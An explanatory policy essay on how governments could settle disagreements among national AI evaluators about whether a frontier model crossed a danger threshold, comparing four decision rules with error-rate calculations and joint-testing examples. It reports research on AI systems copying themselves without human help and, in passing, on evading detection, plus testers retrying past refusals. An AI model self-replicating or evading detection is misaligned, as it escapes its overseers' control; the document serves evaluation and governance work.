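# How to decide when national evaluators disagree about whether a frontier AI model has crossed a capability threshold

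## Capability thresholds, national evaluators and the four rules

A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability in an AI model that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt to work on the model. AI companies began publishing policies based on such thresholds in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the private evaluation organisation METR. The policies cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Several governments have since set up institutes that test the same models. Two institutes can disagree about a model, for instance because one had deeper access to it. If one concludes that the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon and the other concludes that it could not, somebody has to decide whether the developer must stop work on it.

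Four rules could settle a disagreement between national evaluators: the strictest finding prevails, a majority of institutes decides, the developer's home country decides, or one credible finding triggers a pause. Any of these rules can lead to pausing a model that has not crossed the threshold (a false alarm) or failing to pause one that has (a miss).

### From a threshold to a pause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, is one example. Version 2, which METR excerpted in December 2025, has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment,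 it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a Critical model, it requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, so a Critical finding can delay training. Under its own framework, Meta stops development if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

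The developer first describes a route by which a model could cause severe harm and works out what ability that route requires. Testers then try to bring out the model's full ability with prompts, tools and effort, a process called elicitation. Someone compares the results with the description and reaches a finding that the model has or has not crossed the threshold. If it has, and the safeguards are too weak for such a model, a pause follows. A pause can halt training, internal use or release. These burdens are very different because a developer under a release pause may go on training.

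The comparison step takes judgement as well as a test score. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. His reason is that answering questions about biology falls far short of helping a non-expert build a weapon. Two competent evaluators could therefore reach opposite findings from the same pass.

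The term "capability threshold" is also used in two senses. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 166 experts, defines it by a model's capabilities together with adequate mitigations, and warns that other people use it for the capabilities alone. The narrower sense is the one used here. Suppose two governments' institutes agree on what a model can do but disagree on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The broader definition would make this a disagreement about the threshold, but under the narrower one they agree about the threshold and disagree about what to do next, so a rule for combining findings would not help them.

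A finding that a model has crossed a threshold leads to a pause less reliably than the frameworks suggest. Schuett and colleagues found that experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. Most also wanted companies to disclose a breach, but they did not agree on what else companies should do. METR counted twelve published company policies in December 2025, of which nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve also had provisions for changing the policy, so these counts may soon be out of date.

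Legislators and regulators have started to require thresholds, but they let companies write them. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. A national institute that tests a model therefore applies either the developer's wording or its own.

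### Who the national evaluators are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, tests models by agreement with their developers. British officials have told AI firms that they expect full visibility of new models and have threatened to legislate for it, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The threat suggests that the institute has no legal right of access.

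Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes it as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models. It too has worked through agreements with companies, signing testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute. The name may have changed again, because an Associated Press story of 30 November 2026, published by WSOC-TV as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The story puts its budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British institute receives.

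The EU AI Office is backed by a statute, the EU AI Act. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), makes the Office responsible for revising that figure, and keeps non-compliant AI systems off the EU market. China had no official national institute when they wrote in 2025, though other researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together do similar work.

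Ten of these governments and blocs, but not China, belong to the same network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

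The network works on testing methods. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise in which Singapore, Japan and the UK led a group of members in checking whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, partly to make the testing itself more consistent. Such work should make conflicting findings rarer, but it gives members no procedure for resolving those that still occur. The British government describes the network's purpose as shared scientific understanding and recognised approaches to measurement, and does not include joint verdicts on particular models. Britain and Canada went a little further in October 2026, when they agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and to develop standards that work across both countries, as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer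 reports in *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), but their agreement does not specify whose finding would count if they disagreed.

### The four rules as functions

Each rule turns a set of findings into an action. The panel consists of the *n* evaluators whose findings count. Each evaluator *i* gives the model a level *v(i)*: 0 if the model has crossed no threshold, 1 if it has reached High, and 2 if it has reached Critical. Evaluator *h* is the one from the developer's home state. For simplicity, we assume that the safeguards are inadequate in every case, so a collective level of 1 means a pause on release and a level of 2 means a pause on both training and release.

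Suppose an American company has built a model, and the British evaluator puts it at 2, the European at 1 and the American at 0.

| Rule | What it returns | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest finding | The highest *v(i)* on the panel | Level 2: training and release pause |
| Majority | The highest level that more than half of the panel say the model has reached | Level 1: release pauses |
| Home country | *v(h)* | Level 0: no pause |
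| Single finding | A provisional pause if at least one early finding passes a credibility test | Depends on what evaluators reported before these verdicts |

The same three verdicts lead to three different outcomes, depending on the rule. The majority result is level 1 (High), although only one of the three evaluators chose it, because the British evaluator's 2 also counts as a vote that the model has reached at least High. Two of the three therefore support High, and only one supports Critical. When findings are yes or no, the threshold counts as crossed if the yes votes exceed *n*/2, so a tie on an even panel counts as not crossed. If all ten members of the network sat on the panel, six would have to vote yes to pause a model.

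The table covers only cases where every evaluator has tested the model and reported. An evaluator without access has no *v(i)*, so each rule needs an additional convention for handling the missing value.

The single-finding rule uses early evidence rather than final verdicts. Let *e(i)* be 1 if evaluator *i* reports early evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, and let *c(i)* be 1 if that evidence passes the credibility test, for example because a second team can reproduce the result. The developer must pause as soon as *e(i)* × *c(i)* equals 1 for any member of the panel. Proposals for coordinated pausing among AI companies use a similar trigger. The pause is provisional and lasts until the evaluators reach final verdicts or a deadline expires. One of the other three rules is then needed to combine the final verdicts.

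One alarmed evaluator is enough to trigger either the single-finding rule or the strictest-finding rule, and the two would give the same answer if every finding were final, yes-or-no and able to pass the credibility test. In ordinary cases they can give different answers. Suppose the British evaluator reports a worrying early result in March, the result passes the credibility test, and by May further work has shown that it came from a faulty test environment. The developer pauses from March to May under the single-finding rule but never pauses under the strictest-finding rule, because no final verdict went against the model. Or suppose an evaluator issues a final verdict of Critical and refuses to show its evidence to anyone. The strictest-finding rule binds everybody to that verdict, while the single-finding rule has no effect because evidence that nobody else has seen cannot pass the credibility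 test.

### A choice that current proposals leave open

The conditional AI safety treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues comes closest to needing such a rule. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would undergo audits at intervals during development, including evaluations by AI safety institutes (AISIs) or other public bodies with deep access to the model. If "AISIs determine that a model poses unacceptable risk", the states parties must ensure that development pauses. The recommendations do not specify how many institutes must determine this, or what happens if they disagree.

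The wording can support at least three of the four rules. One sentence earlier, Scholefield and colleagues write that "AISIs should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". If that means every institute, then one unconvinced institute can hold a model back, which amounts to the strictest-finding rule. The trigger clause reads more like a group decision, which the institutes would usually make by majority vote, although the words would also fit a unanimity requirement. Scholefield and colleagues also say that institutes would probably need to recognise each other's evaluation results, because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction. Taken strictly, that comes close to the home-country rule.

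The gap matters because the treaty leaves enforcement to the states, and Scholefield and colleagues want both the United States and China to be parties. A government might have to halt its own company's work because foreign institutes found a problem, even if its own institute had found nothing wrong. The missing number determines whether the government would have that duty.

Some of the other plans they review would give the task to a single international body, such as the AI safety agency that the campaign group PauseAI has proposed. That would end conflicts between national findings only in form, because the agency's members could still disagree and would need their own voting rule.

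Governments took action on frontier AI in 2026, but did not address this point. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The wording presupposes that someone has already established that a threshold was crossed, and the response it describes is a meeting. The Call is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China and Britain were not among its 22 initial signatories, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

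A few days later the United States and China agreed to hold what the US government calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said the two governments would still have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models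 before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but exchanging test methods does not commit either side to accept the other's findings.

A rule for settling such disagreements is most likely to come from Britain's plans for its G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street sets out in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. One guardrail is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, but it does not cover disagreements between the experts of two countries. Burnham also promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The leaders' summit that could adopt the compact is on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls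 for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act, The Straits Times reports in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

He also faces an American president who told the UN in September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. As long as that position holds, something close to the home-country rule applies by default, at least to training. A foreign government that finds an American model dangerous may be able to keep it off its market, but only the US government can order the company to stop building it.

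## Why evaluators reach different verdicts on the same model

Two evaluators can disagree about the same model because their test code contains errors, because one works harder to elicit the model's abilities, or because they receive different versions. They can also define the threshold differently, worry about different threats or tolerate different amounts of risk. Joint technical work can remove coding errors before anyone needs a rule for settling disagreements. It can also remove most differences in elicitation and model version if the evaluators share their methods and the developer gives them equal access. Negotiators could agree on one definition of the threshold, but governments would still differ over threats and risk because they want to protect different things and some are more cautious than others.

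### Errors in test code and grading

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as a trial run for international testing. They used three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers), and their technical staff met weekly to compare notes. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they wanted to learn about testing methods and accepted that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones.

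One of those two, GSM8K, consists of school maths word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore nevertheless measured an accuracy of 89.9%, while Britain measured 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and how many tokens (word fragments) they let the model write while it reasoned. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

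If the threshold on this test had been 92%, Singapore would have reported before the debugging that the model fell short, while the other two evaluators would have reported a crossing. Any of the four rules would then have been settling a disagreement caused by a software fault. After the debugging, all three scores were above 92%, but they still differed. With a threshold of 95%, Britain's 94.8% (±0.6 points) would fall short while the other two scores would clear it.

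Singapore's error made the model look weaker than it was. Errors of this kind often do, because the model loses marks when a program misses its correct answers or cuts off its reasoning. The same thing may have happened in the network's later exercise on agents, which are models that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents ran into faults in the test machines, such as missing files, on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but UK AISI thinks the faults may have lowered the success rates. An evaluator who finds that a model has *not* crossed a threshold therefore has a particular reason to let somebody else check the code.

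The exercise on agents also exposed a weakness in grading. Nine members of the network took part and published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The United States did not take part, although the cyber tests used the American institute's version of one benchmark.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the exercise that Singapore led, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models graded whether each agent had behaved safely, and human graders judged the same records. The humans disagreed with one grader model in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and with the other in 23–41%.

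For most languages, the grader models were too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the grader models classed the request as harmless. In other tasks, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The humans failed it for partial compliance, while some grader models passed it because it had not finished the task. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both grader models were stricter than the humans.

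An institute that grades by machine may therefore rate the same model as safer than an institute that has people read the records. The size of the effect is uncertain because each model ran only once in each language, and the exercise graded safe behaviour rather than dangerous ability. The choice of grader matters less for tasks with checkable answers, such as many cyber tasks, and more when someone has to judge written advice on biology.

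Human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other. They differed over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and some gave a pass or fail to records that others marked as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues recommend that testers resolve ambiguities in tasks before grading. Evaluators can do this together even if they have no rule for combining their verdicts.

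### Elicitation effort

The 2024 pilot produced a second gap, on SQuAD 2.0, that debugging could not close. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, but some of its questions can't be answered from the given text, so it also measures how readily a model makes things up. The institutes followed the same broad strategy but deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team asked the model to reason step by step, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning, although Singapore supplied four examples and Britain none.

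The American team obtained an F1 score of 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. F1 combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gives. The American and British margins of error were below half a point, so chance cannot explain the gap of more than nine points between them. Each team correctly measured what the model did under that team's instructions.

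CAISI found a similar effect in 2026 when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI used a prompt from the developer that prescribed the layout of each answer. Without that prompt, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

Some settings matter less. In the cyber part of the exercise on agents, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two models the same basic set-up and then varied one setting at a time. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt brought almost no extra successes, although UK AISI warns that a low limit could hide the ability of stronger models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results. Seah and colleagues call it Model E and UK AISI calls it Model F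 in its summary, so one account seems to have swapped the labels.

How evaluators count successes can matter more than any of these. Seah and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each task in a benchmark of 79 cyber tasks. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 57% of the tasks, and the other in 49%. An evaluator who counts a task as solved after one success in ten will report a much higher figure than one who averages the attempts. Counting a single success is appropriate if an attacker can easily retry, and averaging if the attacker gets only one chance.

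Evaluators can remove much of this disagreement by pooling their results. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, so a low score after little effort does not contradict a high score after more effort. Britain's score of 73.3 shows that the model can score at least that high. If the American team shares its prompts and the British team reproduces the 82.7, both teams have reason to use the higher score.

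A serious objection to always taking the highest score is that tuning prompts to one benchmark may teach the model what that test rewards, and some of the gain may disappear in real use. Evaluators would have to agree on how much tuning is fair. The three institutes concluded that the right amount depends on the purpose of the test, and reported a range of scores across different strategies instead of choosing one.

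### The SQuAD scores under the four rules

Suppose, for illustration, that a score of 80 on SQuAD 2.0 marked a danger threshold, and that crossing it meant a pause on release. The American institute finds that Llama 3.1 405B has crossed it, but the British and Singaporean institutes find that it has not. Meta is American, so the United States is the home country. The last column shows what would happen if Meta were British.

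| Rule | Home country: United States | Home country: United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest finding | Pause | Pause |
| Majority | No pause (one of three) | No pause (one of three) |
| Home country | Pause | No pause |
| Single finding | Provisional pause if the American result passes the credibility test | The same |

Moving the company's headquarters changes the outcome under the home-country rule, even though the model and the three scores stay the same. If the rule is used to combine the final verdicts, a provisional pause continues for an American company and ends for a British one.

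Where the threshold is set matters as much as the rule. The institutes disagree only if it is above 73.3 and no higher than 82.7. Below that range all three find a crossing, and above it none does, so the choice of rule makes no difference. At a threshold of 75, Singapore would join the United States in finding a crossing, which would change the majority result to a pause, although Britain would still find no crossing.

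Sharing prompts could make the rule irrelevant at a threshold of 80 too. If the credibility test requires a second team to reproduce the American result, the British team has to run the American prompts. If it also gets 82.7, it must either change its verdict or explain why those prompts produce a misleading score. If all three institutes used basic prompts instead, they would probably all report a score below 80, and no rule would pause the model. The choice of a common method can therefore decide the outcome before anyone votes, so governments have reason to care who makes that choice.

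### Model version and access

Evaluators may test different systems under the same model name. When CAISI compared the abilities of GLM-5.2 with those of three closed American models, it used versions of the American models without the system-level safeguards that their developers apply to the public versions. An institute with access only to the public versions would get more refusals and could mistake them for a lack of ability.

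Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make it easier for two institutes to test the same system, but each institute must still choose how to run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers in a compressed form because Z.ai, the developer, appeared to serve that form to users. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that neither the compression nor its own set-up had weakened the model. It also warned that testing through a company's online service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

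Testers can also handle refusals differently. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused cyber tasks during British tests, and that the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. A team that counted each refusal as a failure would have rated the model as less capable.

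A developer can remove most of these differences by giving every evaluator the same version of the model, with the same safeguards turned off, for the same length of time. The evaluators can then confirm that their set-ups match by reproducing a few known scores, as CAISI did. These steps don't help an evaluator that gets no access from the developer.

### Where each evaluator draws the threshold

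Evaluators can also agree about what a model did but disagree about whether it crossed the threshold. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that systems built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had crossed a widely recognised red line by copying themselves without human help. That finding depends on the definition in their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which counted a replication as successful if a running AI system created another one that had the same functions, kept running and was separate from the original.

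In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the same group (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) kept nearly the same definition and specified that the copy must run on a device the system can access. They found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate.

In April 2025 the UK institute released RepliBench, which tests the component skills of replication separately, and reached the opposite verdict. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared the British work with the second Fudan paper in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They thought the British results suggested that the models fell short of what autonomous replication requires. They rated the Fudan work as weak evidence that AI systems have the ability and the British work as weak evidence that they lack it, and called the overall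 case "speculative".

Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of replication. The Fudan definition requires only a working copy on an accessible machine. Uuk and colleagues point out that neither team showed a system sustaining itself under realistic conditions, where it would have to do things such as acquire resources, evade detection and obtain more computing power. An evaluator who required all of that could accept every Fudan result and still conclude that no model had crossed the threshold.

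Differences between the models may also explain some of the conflict. The Fudan team chose open-weight models because a system cannot make an independent copy of a model that it reaches only through a company's servers. An evaluator of closed models has to test something else, such as the separate skills that copying requires.

Fudan is a university, but two national institutes could disagree in the same way, particularly while legislators let companies word their own thresholds. Governments could prevent this by agreeing on the wording before any test begins. For self-replication, they would have to specify who supplies the machine, how long the copy must survive and whether the system has to pay for its own computing. Agreeing after the results would be harder, because each government would know which companies would have to pause under each wording.

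### Which threat each evaluator assumes

A shared definition such as "meaningful help with a cyberattack" still leaves open who the attacker is and how much work the model has to do alone. UK AISI's 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 show how much this can matter. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific cyber skill, the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from beginning to end, it performed only about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

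Two governments could both set their threshold at the level of Opus 4.6 and still reach different verdicts on the same model. One government, worried about skilled criminals who use a model for single steps of an attack, would rely on the narrow tasks and conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. The other might worry more about a model that attacks on its own, so it would rely on the ranges and conclude that the threshold had not been crossed. Sharing all their code and logs might not bring them closer to agreement, because they are concerned with different threats.

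UK AISI itself treats the ranges as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and cannot always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it had trouble sustaining long tasks. The ranges also lack active defenders, so a government worried about poorly defended hospitals might accept them as realistic, while one worried about a well-guarded power grid might not.

Two national institutes have published findings on the same two 2026 models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the findings do not conflict. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which matches the British result on narrow tasks even though the two institutes used different tests.

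CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models, and UK AISI placed it about five months behind. Both figures can be right, because CAISI's covers five fields, including mathematics and natural sciences, while UK AISI's covers only narrow cyber tasks.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Neither institute was deciding whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and no pause depended on their findings. Both models were open-weight, and both were Chinese, so neither institute was judging a company from its own country.

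### Tolerance of risk

Two evaluators may agree on the tests, the threshold and the threat, and still return different verdicts because the evidence leaves room for doubt. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. An evaluator who reports a crossing faces an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. An evaluator who reports none faces an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Reporting a crossing is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which works out as:

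*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Evaluators can reach different verdicts without any scientific disagreement. Suppose two evaluators both estimate a 20% probability that a model has crossed the threshold. One believes a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, so its cut-off is 10% and it reports a crossing. The other reports none, because it believes a miss would be only twice as bad, which puts its cut-off at about 33%.

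Evaluators can also reach different verdicts because they apply different standards to the same evidence. Uuk and colleagues reviewed the research on situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, and judged it "weakly implausible" that AI systems had this ability. Scoring the same studies more strictly changed the verdict to "highly implausible", and scoring them more generously could change it to "weakly plausible".

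More testing would reduce the doubt but might not remove it. Uuk and colleagues argue that researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities responsibly. For example, nobody can responsibly release a model onto the open internet to find out whether it would escape. They conclude that weak evidence of a catastrophic risk is a reason to gather more evidence, not to dismiss the risk or raise a short-term alarm. That advice doesn't settle whether a developer should pause in the meantime, so a cautious government and a relaxed one could both claim to be following it.

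Evaluators could at least show the source of such a disagreement by publishing their estimate of *p* with the verdict. If two institutes both published 20% but reached different verdicts, their governments would know that the disagreement was about how much risk to accept, and that more testing was unlikely to resolve it. The rule for deciding between the verdicts would then determine whose tolerance of risk prevails.

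## False alarms and missed dangers under each rule

This comparison assumes for now that all evaluators are equally accurate and that their mistakes are independent. Each reports a crossing for a fraction *a* of models that have not crossed the threshold (its false-alarm rate) and fails to report one for a fraction *b* of models that have (its miss rate). The developer must pause if at least *k* of the *n* evaluators report a crossing.

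The strictest-finding rule sets *k* at 1, and the single-finding rule does too if the finding passes the credibility test. Majority rule on a panel of five sets *k* at 3. Under the home-country rule, one evaluator decides alone.

### The k-of-n formulas

The developer of a harmless model has to pause when *k* or more evaluators make a mistake. The probability that exactly *j* of them do is C(*n*, *j*) × *a*ʲ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* evaluators out of *n*. Adding this up for every *j* from *k* to *n* gives the panel's false-alarm rate.

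A dangerous model avoids a pause when fewer than *k* evaluators detect the danger, so the panel's miss rate is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − *b*)ʲ × *b*ⁿ⁻ʲ for every *j* from 0 to *k* − 1. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses the same sums for committees that accept or reject investment projects.

This example assumes five evaluators, each with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. The miss rate is higher because *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a successful test proves that a model has an ability, whereas a failed test is weak evidence that it lacks one.

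All five evaluators clear a harmless model with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so a rule that requires only one finding gives a false alarm in the other 22.6% of cases. That rule misses a dangerous model only if all five evaluators miss it, which has probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The table's last column assumes that one model in ten has crossed the threshold.

| Findings needed for a pause | Rule | False alarms | Misses | Share of pauses that are needless |
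|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | Strictest finding; single finding | 22.6% | 0.03% | 67% |
| Two of five | None of the four | 2.3% | 0.67% | 17% |
| Three of five | Majority | 0.12% | 5.8% | 1% |
| One lead evaluator | Home country | 5% | 20% | 36% |

Requiring a second finding removes nine-tenths of the false alarms and raises the miss rate by less than one percentage point. The lead evaluator has higher rates of both false alarms and misses than a majority. To match the majority, it would have to cut its false alarm rate to 0.12% and its miss rate to 5.8%.

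False alarms also add up because evaluators test each model against several thresholds. If a harmless model faces three tests (for example, biology, cyberattacks and autonomy) and errors on one are unrelated to errors on the others, the one-finding rule pauses the model 54% of the time. Requiring two findings lowers this to 6.6%, and requiring three lowers it to 0.35%.

### How costly a miss has to be

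Let *F* again be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and let *p* now be the probability, before anyone tests the model, that it has crossed the threshold. The expected loss under a rule is:

(1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × *F* + *p* × miss rate × *M*

With *p* at 10%, requiring one finding instead of three raises the false alarm rate by 22.5 percentage points among the 90% of models that are harmless, which adds 0.203 × *F* to the expected harm. It lowers the miss rate by 5.8 points among the 10% that are dangerous, which removes 0.00576 × *M*. The reduction is larger than the increase when a miss does more than about 35 times as much harm as a needless pause.

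The two-finding rule does less expected harm than the majority rule once a miss is 3.8 times as harmful as a needless pause. The one-finding rule does less expected harm than the two-finding rule only once a miss is about 286 times as harmful as a needless pause.

The reason is that the probability of a crossing depends heavily on how many evaluators report one. If three of the five do, the probability that the model has crossed rises from 10% to 95%. If two do, it rises to 21%. If only one does, it falls to 0.35%, because the four clearances outweigh the one alarm. Pausing over a 0.35% chance makes sense only if a miss is hundreds of times worse than a false alarm.

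The cut-offs are higher when dangerous models are rarer. At *p* = 1%, the two-finding rule leads to the least expected harm when a missed danger is between 41 and about 3,150 times as bad as a false alarm.

These results also depend heavily on the assumed miss rate. If evaluators missed only 5% of dangerous models, matching their false-alarm rate, the majority rule would do the least harm on average until a miss was 171 times as harmful as a needless pause. So the case for acting on fewer findings than a majority depends largely on the claim that tests miss dangerous models more often than they flag safe ones.

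### What a needless pause costs

During a needless pause, customers and researchers go without the model, and the developer goes without the income. A training pause also delays whatever the developer meant to build next. Sah and Stiglitz point out that delay makes a project worth less because its benefits arrive later and competitors may get there first, as in a race for a patent.

A false alarm could also make the world more dangerous if it holds back a careful developer while a less careful rival, beyond the panel's reach, gains ground. Rivals gain ground during a justified pause as well, but the developer has at least avoided releasing a dangerous model.

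Defenders may also need the model. A system that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and a release pause withholds it from both groups. Attackers can meanwhile keep using other models they have. This harm is smaller if the pause covers only general release and lets hospitals, banks and software firms keep using the model.

Needless pauses may also make later alarms less effective. Under the one-finding rule, two-thirds of the pauses in the example are needless, compared with about one in a hundred under the majority rule. A government that has ordered several needless pauses may hesitate to order another, or a developer may fight the next one in court. The one-finding rule's very low calculated miss rate would then be an underestimate, because the formula assumes that developers obey every pause.

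All these costs are hard to estimate, but the cost of a miss is by far the hardest. It equals the chance that a dangerous model leads to a disaster multiplied by the size of the disaster, and there is no record of such disasters to work from. Suppose a needless pause costs $1 billion and a pandemic costs $10 trillion. If an undetected dangerous model had a 1% chance of causing the pandemic, a miss would cost 100 times as much as a false alarm, which favours requiring two findings. If the chance were 10%, a miss would cost 1,000 times as much, which favours requiring only one. No available evidence can settle whether the chance is 1% or 10%.

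When all five evaluators clear a model in the example, there is still about a 1 in 22,000 chance that it is dangerous. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than 22,000 times as bad as a needless pause should therefore pause every model whatever the evaluators find, which makes testing pointless. This includes anyone who puts no limit on how bad human extinction would be.

A government could check what its preferred rule implies about how bad a miss is compared with a needless pause, instead of setting an exact ratio itself. With the error rates assumed here and *p* at 10%, choosing majority rule rather than a two-finding rule means treating a miss as less than four times as bad as a needless pause. That is hard to defend for a threshold about biological weapons, but would be easier to defend for one about a moderate increase in fraud.

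### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Releasing a model can be treated like accepting a project. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy it needs approval from only one unit.

The strictest-finding rule works like a hierarchy, because one adverse finding stops the model. In a polyarchy, a developer could go from one evaluator to the next until one cleared its model. With the same five evaluators, false alarms would almost disappear, but 67% of dangerous models would be cleared.

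The two forms also differ in how much testing they need. Sah and Stiglitz assume that each level of a hierarchy looks only at what the previous level has approved. By their formula, a dangerous model in the example would undergo 1.25 tests on average, and a harmless one 4.5. If all five evaluators test at the same time, as in a committee, every model undergoes five tests. But if each test takes a month, the developer of a harmless model would wait one month instead of four and a half. For a frontier model, the extra tests probably cost less than the delay.

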